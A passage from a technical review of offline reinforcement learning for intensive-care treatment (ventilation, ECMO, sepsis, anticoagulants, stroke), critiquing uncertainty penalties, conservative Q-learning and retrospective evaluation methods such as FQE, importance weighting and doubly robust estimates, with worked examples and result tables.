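| Synthetic with added noise | 1.064 ± 0.031 | 0.947 ± 0.094 | 1.223 ± 0.106 |
| Patient records | 0.420 ± 0.139 | 0.373 ± 0.129 | 0.687 ± 0.106 |

The uncertainty penalty lowered the average reward in all three cases, though the loss was small compared with the spread in rewards except on the noisy data. The evidence that it made the policy too conservative is weaker. On the patient records, MOPO's score for abrupt changes was 0.984, about twice MBPO's 0.459, which would be surprising if the policy were too conservative. MOPO's reward also varied more than MBPO's on the synthetic data, but CORMPO's varied about as much as MOPO's.

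The paper gives results for only one setting of MOPO, which might have done better with a lighter uncertainty penalty. For CORMPO, Tumay and colleagues chose the weights by testing candidate policies in the same digital twin that produced the final scores. This can inflate CORMPO's result, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

The run with added noise is the best evidence for the density penalty because it used no reward shaping. CORMPO beat MBPO by 0.159 in that run. Tumay and colleagues emphasise that CORMPO's reward barely changed when they added noise, but for that run they had also turned off the shaping and made λ 16 times as large.

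The results also depend on the density estimator. On the patient records, replacing the original estimator with a neural network lowered the reward from 0.687 to 0.516. This was still above MBPO's 0.420 but below the 0.557 that doctors' decisions scored in the twin.

#### How far to trust the twin

When Tumay and colleagues ran the doctors' actual decisions through the twin, it gave rewards up to 60% higher than those in the records. They call this gap tolerable, but it is about twice the reported gain. The twin's average prediction error was 4.90 when the pump level stayed the same and 7.47 when it changed, so it may overstate some policies' rewards more than others. This could change the policies' ranking, which an equal overstatement would not.

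There are also few records of unstable patients at low pump levels. The twin therefore has the least data on the patients who are most important for a safety test, because they would show the harm from turning the pump down too early.

### T-CQL and simulated patients on ventilators

POLAR's tests and the comparison of MBPO with MOPO show the effect of adding an uncertainty penalty to a method. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) don't report such a comparison, but they used a simulator that depends less on the training records.

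The T-CQL system chooses five ventilator settings every two hours, from 13,440 possible combinations. The training and test records together covered 11,585 patients and 994,080 hours. That is an average of about 37 two-hour steps per combination, before dividing them by patient state.

T-CQL builds on conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of treatments that doctors rarely chose. It makes this effect stronger in states where it estimates more uncertainty:

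$$\alpha(S) = \alpha_0\,e^{\beta u(S)}$$

where $S$ is the patient's recent history, $\alpha_0$ is the ordinary conservative weight and $\beta$ controls how quickly it grows. To calculate $u(S)$, a small part of the network produces one number for each time step in the history, and the algorithm takes the variance of those numbers.

This measure of epistemic uncertainty is questionable because it depends on how much the network's description of the patient changes over time. A patient whose condition is changing quickly could get a high value even if the records contain thousands of similar cases, while a stable but very unusual patient could get a value near zero.

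Another problem is that the training objective, as Yu and colleagues write it, doesn't train $u(S)$ to match the model's errors. The objective includes $u(S)$ only in the weight, and the term that weight multiplies can't be negative. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the numbers equal at every time step, which brings $u(S)$ to zero and leaves ordinary conservative Q-learning, though the software may prevent this.

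#### The test on 98 digital twins

These twins use equations for airflow, gas exchange and blood flow that researchers have developed and checked over many years. Yu and colleagues created 98 simulated patients by varying properties such as lung stiffness within ranges calibrated to patients at a hospital in Aachen. The policies learned from a separate source, US intensive-care records, so gaps in those records don't directly affect how a twin responds to an unusual setting.

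A policy met the safety targets if it kept oxygen and carbon dioxide within set limits and peak airway pressure at or below 35 cmH₂O. The table also gives the fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) score, which estimates a policy's value from recorded data.

| Policy | FQE score | Safety targets met in twins | Driving pressure reduced in twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 44% | 38% |
| BCQ (stays close to recorded actions) | 0.63 | 42% | 41% |
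| DeepVent (conservative Q-learning) | 0.79 | 35% | 34% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48% | 45% |

Driving pressure is the pressure difference that inflates the lungs, and lower values reduce the risk of injury. T-CQL did best on both twin measures, but its safety advantage over clinicians is small. The exact percentages correspond to 47 of the 98 twins meeting every target under T-CQL, compared with 43 under clinicians. More than half of the twins still missed at least one target under T-CQL.

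The difference from DeepVent corresponds to 13 twins, but it can't be attributed to the uncertainty-dependent weight because T-CQL also uses a transformer network that takes the patient's recent history as input, and an extra training term that keeps its Q-values stable when one time step is missing. Retraining with $\beta$ set to zero would have isolated the weight's effect, because $\alpha(S)$ would then equal $\alpha_0$ for every patient. Testing several positive values of $\beta$ would also have shown when the extra caution starts to reduce the benefit.

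The results from the twins are somewhat better evidence about conservatism in general. Double DQN, a form of Q-learning without a conservative term, met the safety targets in 22% of twins, compared with 35% for DeepVent. It also gave unfamiliar cases average values above the theoretical maximum, the kind of overestimate that conservative methods are designed to prevent. But conservatism alone did not make DeepVent safer than clinicians, who met the targets in 44% of twins.

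DeepVent's FQE scores were well above those of clinicians and BCQ, but it performed worse than both on the twins. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that scores calculated from past records can be unreliable guides to how a policy performs when its own choices determine what happens next.

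## Tests on patient records

In tests on patient records, researchers usually report a learned policy's estimated value, often from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), and how often its choices match the doctors'. Some treat that agreement as a measure of safety.

### Estimated value against agreement

In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) measured how value and agreement change as a policy becomes more cautious. They studied 78 children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Every hour, the policy raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of four settings: the machine's blood flow, its oxygen flow, and the oxygen concentrations of the machine and the ventilator. The reward is the hourly change in a stability score, which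 covers measurements such as blood pressure and lactate, plus a brain injury term that subtracts 5 points for a child's first abnormal neurological assessment and adds 5 for recovery.

The method limits the policy by counting how often doctors took each action, rather than by penalising uncertainty. The researchers grouped the recorded hours into 100 clusters of similar patient condition. They call an action supported if doctors took it at least 5, 10 or 15 times in the cluster. The policy takes each unsupported action as often as doctors did, and otherwise takes the supported action with the highest Q-value. Suppose doctors left a setting unchanged in 90% of a cluster's hours, raised it in 7% and lowered it in 3%, and only lowering it is unsupported. The policy then lowers it 3% of the time and otherwise takes whichever of the other two actions has the higher Q-value. The researchers also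 apply this rule to the training targets.

| Policy | Estimated value (FQE) | Disagreement with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained learning | −0.18 | 0.68 |
| Threshold of 5 | −3.04 | 0.20 |
| Threshold of 10 | −3.56 | 0.11 |
| Threshold of 15 | −3.56 | 0.09 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.32 | 0.06 |

Without a threshold, the policy would differ from the doctors on an average of 2.7 of the four controls each hour. A threshold of 5 reduces this to 0.8 and keeps 31% of the gain in estimated value over imitation. A threshold of 10 keeps 18%, and raising it to 15 brings the policy slightly closer to the doctors without reducing the gain further. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from choices that doctors seldom made in similar children, and the estimates are least reliable for those choices.

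The thresholds are high for such a small dataset. Each training set held about 4,200 hours, or an average of 42 per cluster. If doctors changed a setting in 10% of hours, an average cluster would contain about four changes, so even a threshold of 5 would leave many changes unsupported. The thresholds also apply to hours rather than children, so five hours from a single child can be enough to make an action supported.

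FQE, which produced the value estimates, used the same kind of model and the same training data as the unconstrained learning, so it can repeat the overestimates that shaped that policy. It also ran for ten iterations, each extending the forecast by one hour, so the estimates cover roughly the first ten hours of records that averaged 80 hours per child. They would miss a brain injury that appeared on the third day.

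Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues combine value and agreement with doctors in a "Performance-Safety Balance Score", which is highest at a threshold of 5 (0.65, compared with 0.47 for unconstrained learning and 0.50 for imitation). The score is a harmonic mean, so by design it favours policies between those two extremes, and it counts agreement with doctors as safety. The researchers state that neither FQE nor agreement with past practice establishes that a policy is beneficial or safe.

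### A penalty for unusual cases

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, tested a penalty called Geometric Pessimism on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 25 dose combinations. The method treats each recorded step as a point whose coordinates are the patient's measurements and the treatment. It calculates the average distance to the ten nearest recorded points and leaves the closest 30% of steps unpenalised. For the others, $U$ is the distance beyond that cut-off, divided by a typical spread, and the reward becomes

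$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\left(2 - \frac{1.5}{1+U}\right)U$$

The penalty is 1.25λ when $U$ is 1 and 6.8λ when $U$ is 4, so it grows slightly faster than the distance.

Like other distance measures, this penalty reflects how unusual a recorded case is, not how uncertain its Q-value is. It never applies directly to a treatment that doctors did not give, because the underlying algorithm, implicit Q-learning, trains only on recorded actions and Wanjari calculates penalties only for those actions. His proof that the method underestimates true values concerns a different penalty, which lowers an action's Q-value in proportion to its distance from the nearest record and is therefore zero for recorded actions. The penalty he actually uses falls on about 70% of recorded steps, however many patients the hospital treats.

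The comparison does isolate the penalty's effect, because the two versions are otherwise the same.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with doctors, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with doctors, final steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Gain in the model's own Q-value over doctors' choices | −0.017 | 0.014 |
| Policy entropy | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Deviation from doctors' vasopressor doses | 0.496 | 0.572 |
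| Deviation from doctors' fluid doses | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Agreement on extreme treatments | 98.4% | 97.9% |

Wanjari classes the last three rows as safety measures, and all three are slightly worse with the penalty. He still considers the policy well within safe bounds, and emphasises the gain in Q-value, the lower entropy and the closer agreement in the final steps. He does not report the number of patients, the spread between training runs or an off-policy estimate for the sepsis data, so the differences could be due to chance.

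The gain in Q-value is the weakest of these measures because the same model is used to choose the treatments and to score them. Any policy that always picks its model's highest Q-value will show a gain or a tie, however wrong the model is. In the earlier example of 25 equally good treatments, the apparent gain over a common treatment would be about 3.7 points, while the true gain would be zero. The Q-value also includes the penalty, so if a doctor gave an unusual dose and the policy prefers a common one, part of the gain comes from avoiding the penalty, which does not benefit the patient.

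*Entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the treatments. With 25 treatments it ranges from 0 to 3.2, and Wanjari interprets a lower value as greater confidence. But a policy that gave every patient the highest dose of both drugs would have an entropy of 0.

Agreement with doctors in the final steps can mislead for a different reason. Patients about to leave intensive care often need neither drug, so a policy that gives neither would often match their doctors' choices. For patients who died, agreement means choosing the treatment given just before death, and the recorded choices may reflect a decision to stop active care.

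### What agreement with doctors measures

Agreement with doctors is still a reasonable first check. A policy that hardly ever matches them is probably wrong, and their records contain little evidence about how it would perform. But the measure gives every decision the same weight. One wrong dose can kill a patient in shock, while several doses may work about equally well in a stable patient, as the small gaps between Q-values in the study by Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest. Over 18 independent decisions, a policy that agrees with doctors 99% of the time will depart from them at least once in about one patient in six, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish trivial departures from fatal ones.

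Small differences also add up over a stay. The imitation policy for ECMO disagreed with doctors on only 6% of settings, but with four settings over 80 hours, that is about 19 differences per child. Measuring agreement also gives a policy credit for copying doctors' mistakes as well as their good judgement. If a unit routinely gives too much fluid, the policy with the highest agreement will do the same.

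### Filtering proposals by disagreement

Pei and colleagues built a sepsis system that selects candidate treatments by how closely they match doctors' practice, then chooses among them by estimated value. They trained a language model on 4,043 MIMIC-III patients to predict doctors' doses from a text description of the patient. The model gives a probability for each of the 25 dose combinations, and the system draws eight proposals from those probabilities. A combination with a probability of 5% has a 34% chance of being among the eight, so the system can still consider uncommon doses.

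Three value networks then score the proposals. Each has two outputs, or *heads*, that estimate the same Q-value from different random starts. The system averages the first heads across the three networks, does the same for the second heads, and uses the lower average as the treatment's value. It measures disagreement as the gap between the two averages. It discards proposals with a gap above 0.036, unless all eight exceed that limit, and recommends the remaining proposal with the highest value. On this study's reward scale of −1 to 1, the limit corresponds to 1.8 percentage points of survival. Pei and colleagues chose the limit so that three-quarters of the treatments recorded for a separate group of patients would pass.

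They warn that the gap is only a signal for ranking, not calibrated epistemic uncertainty or a probability that a treatment is safe. It can miss disagreement between the networks because the first heads' estimates and the second heads' estimates are each averaged before they are compared. If the three first heads estimate survival at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the second heads at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, both averages are 0.5 and the gap is zero, even though some estimates are 30 percentage points from the average.

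Pei and colleagues also ran the system without the filter. They repeated the comparison with two other sources of proposals, a larger language model and an ordinary numerical network. The table gives FQE values and doubly robust estimates, which adjust FQE using the weighted outcomes of recorded patients.

| Source of proposals | FQE, no filter | FQE, filter | Doubly robust, no filter | Doubly robust, filter |
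|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model | 0.678 | 0.685 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Larger language model | 0.699 | 0.722 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Numerical network | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Numerical network, second hospital | 0.223 | 0.216 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The filter slightly raised the FQE value for the language models but lowered it by 0.058, or about 3 percentage points of survival, for the numerical network in the main data. Its clearest effect was to make the doubly robust estimates more precise. With the larger language model, the 95% interval narrowed from 0.10–1.08 to 0.76–0.99. A narrower interval makes a policy easier to assess but no safer. Pei and colleagues call the filter a conservative option and do not claim that it adds value.

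The filtered system with the smaller language model scored 0.214 above the doctors on 500 test patients (interval 0.091 to 0.300). This gain is hard to take literally, because the system's estimated value of 0.88 would imply a mortality of about 2%, compared with 15% in the records, after allowing for discounting and assuming stays kept their recorded length. The weighted part of the estimate carried about as much information as 1.9 equally weighted patients. At a second hospital, with 571 patients, the advantage over doctors was 0.058 and its interval included zero.

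The paper also gives an example in which the system keeps a patient on the highest fluid level despite stable blood pressure, normal lactate and a large amount of fluid already given. A hypothetical reviewer then lowers the dose. Measuring disagreement between value networks isn't designed to catch such problems, but a rule about total fluid could.

### Uncertainty about what doctors would have done

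Caution can also apply to the model of the doctors instead of the model of the treatments. *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) took this approach to the first dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. This is a single decision, so there is no later treatment to predict.

Wu and colleagues' method learns by importance sampling, which weights each patient by the new policy's probability of giving the recorded dose, divided by a network's estimate of the doctors' probability of giving it. If the new policy is certain to give the dose, a network that estimates the doctors' probability at 10% gives the patient a weight of 10, and one that estimates it at 2% gives a weight of 50. They trained ten networks and averaged either the probabilities, which gives a weight of 16.7 in this example, or the weights, which gives 30. A third, worst-case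 version trains the policy against a model of the doctors that is itself trained to lower the policy's estimated reward while still predicting the recorded choices.

The study tested these methods on 1,378 MIMIC-III patients who received heparin. The policy chose among three dose levels, and a dose counted as successful if the patient's clotting time on a standard test was between 60 and 100 seconds six hours later. That range is meant to be both safe and effective, but the study did not count bleeding or new clots. The table gives the estimated success rates under two ways of calculating the weights.

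| Model of the doctors | Plain weights | Weights rescaled to sum to one |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 29.5% | 32.1% |
| Ten networks, weights averaged | 31.7% | 33.7% |
| Ten networks, probabilities averaged | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| Worst case | 30.6% | 32.5% |

Every form of caution raised the estimate, but by less than the typical variation between the ten random splits of the data (3 to 5 percentage points). The estimates also depend on a model of the doctors' choices, and that model is itself in doubt.

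For warfarin, another anticoagulant, Wu and colleagues had records of each patient's eventual ideal dose. They simulated doctors who followed two published dosing formulas and checked how often each policy chose the right dose level out of five. The single network's policy with plain weights was right for 59.6% of patients, the policy with averaged weights for 51.6%, and the worst-case policy for 62.6%. Averaging the weights made the policy less accurate overall but more accurate for patients who needed uncommon doses, so a policy with higher overall accuracy can treat these patients worse.

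### Does caution only reproduce doctors' habits?

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) object to methods that only suppress uncertain actions. They argue that conservative Q-learning mainly imitates clinicians, who they say favour short-term rewards, so it is less able to find better long-term strategies. They add that such methods don't control where treatment leads, so a series of individually common doses can still bring a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover.

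Their alternative learns a simulator from the records and limits where the policy may take the simulated patient. A *guardian* classifies each combination of patient state and treatment as inside or outside the recorded range. The algorithm then solves

$$\max_{\pi} V_{r}^{\pi} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{g}^{\pi} \le \bar c_g, \qquad V_{c_j}^{\pi} \le \bar c_j$$

$V_r^{\pi}$ is the policy's expected total reward and $V_g^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted number of steps outside the recorded range. Each $V_{c_j}^{\pi}$ is the expected total of a safety cost, such as one for dangerously low blood pressure, and the $\bar c$ terms are the limits. Inside the boundary, a treatment that doctors chose for 5% of similar patients carries no larger penalty than one they chose for 80%.

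The safety costs measure harm more directly than agreement does, because they refer to the patient's condition. But the limits apply to averages over patients. Ignoring discounting, a limit of 0.1 steps outside the recorded range allows one such step in 10% of patients or ten steps in 1%. A policy could also meet a blood pressure limit on average while a few patients had long periods of low pressure. The limits also depend on the learned simulator, which is least reliable near the edge of the data.

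On MIMIC-III sepsis patients, Yan and colleagues report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality and a 51% increase in reward compared with doctors' decisions. If 15% of patients died, as in Pei and colleagues' data, a 78% reduction would lower mortality to about 3%. An improvement that large needs much stronger support than a retrospective estimate. Yan and colleagues, too, count closer alignment with clinical behaviour among their method's advantages.

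The first part of their objection goes too far. If doctors split evenly between two treatments, conservative Q-learning can learn to choose the better one every time, whereas an imitation policy would give each to half the patients. In the ECMO study, even the strictest threshold had a higher estimated value than imitation. Wanjari's penalty made the policy match doctors' choices less often. The objection is stronger for a treatment that few doctors use, since a heavy penalty can rule it out even if it is better.

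The second part applies more to ordinary conservative Q-learning and to penalties on the final choice than to a penalty inside the Bellman target, because that penalty already includes the uncertainty of later states.

There is still good reason to stay close to the doctors' choices, because a policy that departs from them loses the benefit of anything the doctors knew that isn't in the records. Staying close also need not lower the estimated value much. When Pei and colleagues let their value networks choose freely among all 25 doses, the FQE value was 0.684, almost the same as the 0.685 for filtered proposals from the smaller language model. In the ECMO study, staying close appeared to lower the value much more, but the records can't show how much of that was a real loss to the children.

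Yan and colleagues' method has the same difficulty, because its boundary also comes from past practice. It allows more freedom to choose among treatments that doctors have used, but a dose they never gave to similar patients would normally fall outside the boundary, even if it would help them.

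## What retrospective scores can and cannot show about safety

Researchers mainly use importance weighting, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and doubly robust estimation to estimate how a policy would have performed. All three rely on records of what doctors did. They fail in different ways when the records are sparse, but mostly in the same way when the records omit relevant information.

### Weighting the recorded patients

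In importance weighting, or importance sampling, each decision contributes the ratio used in the anticoagulant study: the policy's probability of giving the recorded treatment, divided by the doctors' estimated probability of giving it. A patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the stay:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\hat\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose five patients each had two decisions, and survival earns +15 and death −15.

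| Patient | First ratio | Second ratio | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +15 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | +15 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −15 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +15 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −15 |

Patient 2 received two treatments. The policy would have given each with a probability of 80%, while doctors gave them with probabilities of 40% and 20%. The basic estimator multiplies each reward by its weight and divides the total by the number of patients, which gives 21.6, although no patient can score above 15. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead and gives 10.8. If patient 2 had died, the weighted estimate would have been −13.2.

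The *effective sample size* measures how many equally weighted patients would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10^2}{65.4} \approx 1.5$$

The number of patients who count towards the score falls quickly as stays get longer. If a policy always recommends a single treatment, one mismatch gives the patient a weight of zero. When doctors follow the recommendation 90% of the time, independently at each of 18 decisions, about 15% of patients match throughout, compared with fewer than 0.2% when doctors follow it 70% of the time.

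The developers of the AI Clinician accepted this limit in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics. They wrote that little can be inferred from the method where the policy and the doctors differ, whichever was right. They also warned that their bootstrap confidence interval might be biased. A bootstrap only resamples patients already in the data, and in the example above about a third of resamples would leave out patient 2. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses 10,000 resamples of 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Using this many resamples makes the ends of the interval more stable but adds no patients who received the recommended treatments.

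Researchers can also limit the weights. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes a small uniform component (5%) into the estimated clinician policy. With 25 treatments, every estimated probability would be at least 0.2%, so no single ratio could exceed 500. The mixing makes the estimate less erratic but biases it, because doctors did not choose at random 5% of the time.

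### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimates

FQE needs no weights. The researcher keeps the policy fixed and trains a new Q-function on the recorded steps, with the target

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

The researcher fits the Q-function to these targets, recalculates the targets and repeats. The policy's estimated value is then the average Q-value of its choices in the patients' first recorded states.

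The target uses the policy's own next choice instead of the highest-valued one, so FQE doesn't search for the maximum again. FQE also learns from every recorded step, including steps from patients whose doctors later departed from the policy. But when the policy would choose a treatment that doctors never gave in state $s'$, the target contains an extrapolated value.

FQE is still much better than reading off the Q-values that the policy learned in training. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared the two on stroke records and found that, over about 450 training runs, the policy's own Q-values implied improvements 5 to 131 times as large as FQE did.

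A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the FQE model and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, each patient contributes

$$\hat V(s) + w\,\bigl[r - \hat Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the model's value for the policy's choice in that state. Suppose the policy always gives treatment A, the model values A at 6, and doctors give A to 20% of patients. Of ten patients, two received A, so each has a weight of 5 and the other eight have a weight of zero. If one of the two survived and the other died, the corrections are 5 × 9 = 45 and 5 × (−21) = −105. Averaged over ten patients, they lower the estimate from 6 to 0.

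With enough data, the estimate is right if either the Q-values or the estimated clinician policy is right. In small samples it can fall outside the possible range. If three of the ten patients had received A and all had survived, the estimate would be 19.5. Pei and colleagues got an estimate of 1.02 for one unfiltered policy, on a scale that ends at 1. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that the correction also depends on the effective sample size. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested two doubly robust estimators and two others based on importance sampling on sepsis records, and judged all four unreliable for that task.

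Using several methods together can expose some errors. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment with simulated patients, argues that agreement between simulation and importance sampling is stronger evidence than either alone. This is true when the concern is a poor simulator or a few heavily weighted patients, but a variable missing from the records can bias both estimates in the same direction.

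### Why a heavier penalty gets a more precise score

A heavier uncertainty penalty often moves a policy towards what doctors did. If the policy becomes identical to the estimated clinician policy, every patient has a weight of 1 and the effective sample size equals the number of patients. The estimate is then the average recorded outcome, which is as precise as the data allow, but using the policy would leave patients no better off.

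This makes it hard to compare penalty weights. Suppose a policy with a light penalty matches doctors on 90% of decisions and one with a heavy penalty matches them on 99%. With 1,000 patients and 18 decisions each, the effective sample sizes are about 150 and 835. If the estimated values are 7.0 and 6.5 on the ±15 scale, the 95% intervals are about 7.0 ± 2.1 and 6.5 ± 0.9. A researcher who picks the policy with the highest lower limit would choose the heavy penalty, because its lower limit is 5.6 and the light penalty's is 4.9. If the estimates are right, that choice lowers survival by 1.7 percentage points. Picking the policy with the highest estimate has the opposite bias, towards light penalties.

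The effective sample size for a whole policy overstates how much evidence the records hold for choosing between two penalty weights. Only patients for whom the weights lead to different treatments help decide between them. Suppose 1,000 patients each had one decision, the weights lead to different treatments for 50 of them, and doctors gave 5% of those 50 the treatment recommended under the lighter penalty. The evidence for the lighter penalty then comes from only two or three patients, even if the published intervals for both policies are narrow.

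### When sicker patients get more treatment

The unrecorded frailty in the earlier example causes *hidden confounding* because it affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Unrecorded severity does the same. Suppose a drug raises survival by five percentage points in both milder and severe illness, and doctors give it mostly to severe cases.

| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
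|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder illness | 200 | 190 (95%) | 800 | 720 (90%) |
| Severe illness | 800 | 440 (55%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 630 (63%) | 1,000 | 820 (82%) |

If the records don't include severity, the drug appears to lower survival by 19 points. The learned Q-values are 3.9 with the drug and 9.6 without it, while the true values for this whole group are 7.5 and 6.0.

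Every member of an ensemble would learn roughly the same wrong values. With 1,000 patients per treatment, the standard errors are about 0.5 and 0.4, so a penalty with λ = 1 barely changes the scores. No penalty weight would reverse the ranking, because the drug has both the lower estimate and the slightly larger uncertainty. More records would not help either. Pace and colleagues split the variance of a Q-value into three parts and show that the aleatoric and epistemic parts can both fall to zero while the part due to hidden confounding remains.

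The same error also affects the evaluation. For a policy that never gives the drug, the true value is 6.0, but FQE, importance weighting and the doubly robust estimate would all return about 9.6, and their agreement would make that figure look reliable.

Intensive-care records contain many measures of severity, so the bias comes from what those measures miss. Unrecorded treatments can also distort a comparison. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) estimates the total organ failure score that MIMIC-III sepsis patients would accumulate if doctors always or never gave intravenous fluid. The comparison method scored the two policies almost equally, at 66.3 and 67.2 (lower is better). The paper's new method, which allows for unrecorded treatments, gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that did not overlap. Its figures may not be closer to the truth, because it also relies on assumptions, but the conclusion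 clearly depends on which assumptions are made.

### Decisions to stop treatment

Doctors may withdraw a vasopressor because the patient is recovering, or because the patient or family has chosen comfort care. Ren and Liao (2026) point out in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* that the records they used have no label to distinguish these two reasons. They also cite a review in which withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84% of patients who died in intensive care.

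An invented case shows how this distorts the values a system learns. Of 1,000 very sick patients on a vasopressor, doctors stop it in 400 who have chosen comfort care, and all 400 die. They continue it in the other 600, of whom 240 survive. From these records, continuing appears to give a 40% chance of survival, or a Q-value of −3. If only 5% of the comfort-care patients would have survived with continued treatment, continuing it for all 1,000 would give 26% survival, or a Q-value of −7.2. The model therefore overstates the value of continuing by 4.2 points, though its standard error is only 0.6. Continuing may still be the right recommendation, but the error also inflates the estimated value of earlier decisions that lead to this state.

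A system that imitates doctors would make a different mistake by stopping the drug in 40% of such patients, including people who want full treatment. A penalty for rare actions would not prevent this, because stopping is well supported in the data, with 400 records.

Ren and Liao looked for this kind of copying in two models trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT imitates doctors and takes their earlier doses as input. HCT-RL takes only the patient's condition as input and includes a conservative Q-learning term. MedDT scored better on the standard measures, with a much smaller error in predicting doctors' doses and an FQE score of 65.3, compared with 63.4 for HCT-RL.

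The researchers then set each patient's lactate to 15 different levels and left the other measurements unchanged. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment as lactate rises. HCT-RL's recommended combined dose of fluid and vasopressor rose by about 10%, while MedDT's fell by about 15% before partly recovering at the highest levels. In another test, the researchers lowered blood pressure, either alone or while raising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL's recommended vasopressor dose increased faster when all three signs worsened, while MedDT's recommendations were almost the same in both cases. On MIMIC-IV patients, MedDT recommended less vasopressor when all three worsened.

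Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's behaviour to end-of-life care, which is plausible, but they couldn't confirm it without labels. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute their different behaviour to the conservative term, and the lactate and blood pressure results come from one training run of each model. Changing lactate alone can also create patients unlike any real one. The researchers go too far when they describe FQE as a measure of imitation, since a policy can score well by departing from what doctors do, as the unconstrained ECMO policy did. Their tests still found behaviour that a doctor would question and that the FQE scores did not reveal.

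### Treatments paired with the wrong moment

Some errors arise when researchers prepare the data. Shengpu Tang, Sonali Parbhoo and colleagues described one in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. Sepsis studies usually cut each stay into windows of equal length, summarise the patient's measurements in each window, and pair that summary with the treatment given in the same window. But the summary can include measurements taken after the doctor acted.

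Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 8:30, the doctor starts noradrenaline at 9:00, and the pressure is normal from 9:30 until the window ends at noon. The average pressure for the window looks nearly normal, so the system learns that doctors give noradrenaline to patients with nearly normal pressure, and it attributes whatever happens after noon to the drug. Shifting the treatments back by one step fixes this by pairing each summary with the treatment in the next window.

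According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the sepsis papers the team examined had made this mistake, including some of the team's own work. Policies trained on misaligned data recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. In simulations built from clinical data, such policies left mortality unchanged, while correcting the alignment reduced it by 8–10%. Because the patients were simulated, the contrast between the two results is more informative than the size of the decrease.

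If the test data have the same misalignment, the policy's score is inflated and the flaw stays hidden. An uncertainty penalty wouldn't reveal it either, because networks trained on thousands of wrongly paired records can still make very similar predictions.

A related problem comes from temporal resampling, which forces irregularly timed decisions into fixed intervals. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that resampling substantially worsened policies in a grid world and a diabetes simulator, partly because it created patient histories that never happened. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, adds that standard retrospective evaluation can't detect the damage when researchers have resampled the test data in the same way.

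### Prognosis mistaken for benefit

Rhee's stroke study reports an unusually thorough attempt to explain away an apparent gain. It covers 44,894 patients from a South Korean registry, six combinations of drugs to prevent clots or lower cholesterol, and two decision points, early in the hospital stay and at discharge. The main reward depends on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee trained the main policies with conservative Q-learning and compared them with doctors using FQE. Importance sampling was not feasible because the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people.

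He then trained a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, and subtracted that prediction from the reward.

| Reward | Advantage over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| Three-month outcome and early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Three-month outcome, prognosis removed | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
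| Both, prognosis removed | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| One-year outcome, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

One point of disability is worth 0.167 on this scale, so even the +0.0101 is only about 6% of a point. It had a p-value of 0.0002 and passed a standard check for unrecorded confounders, so a reader could easily have taken it as strong evidence of a small benefit.

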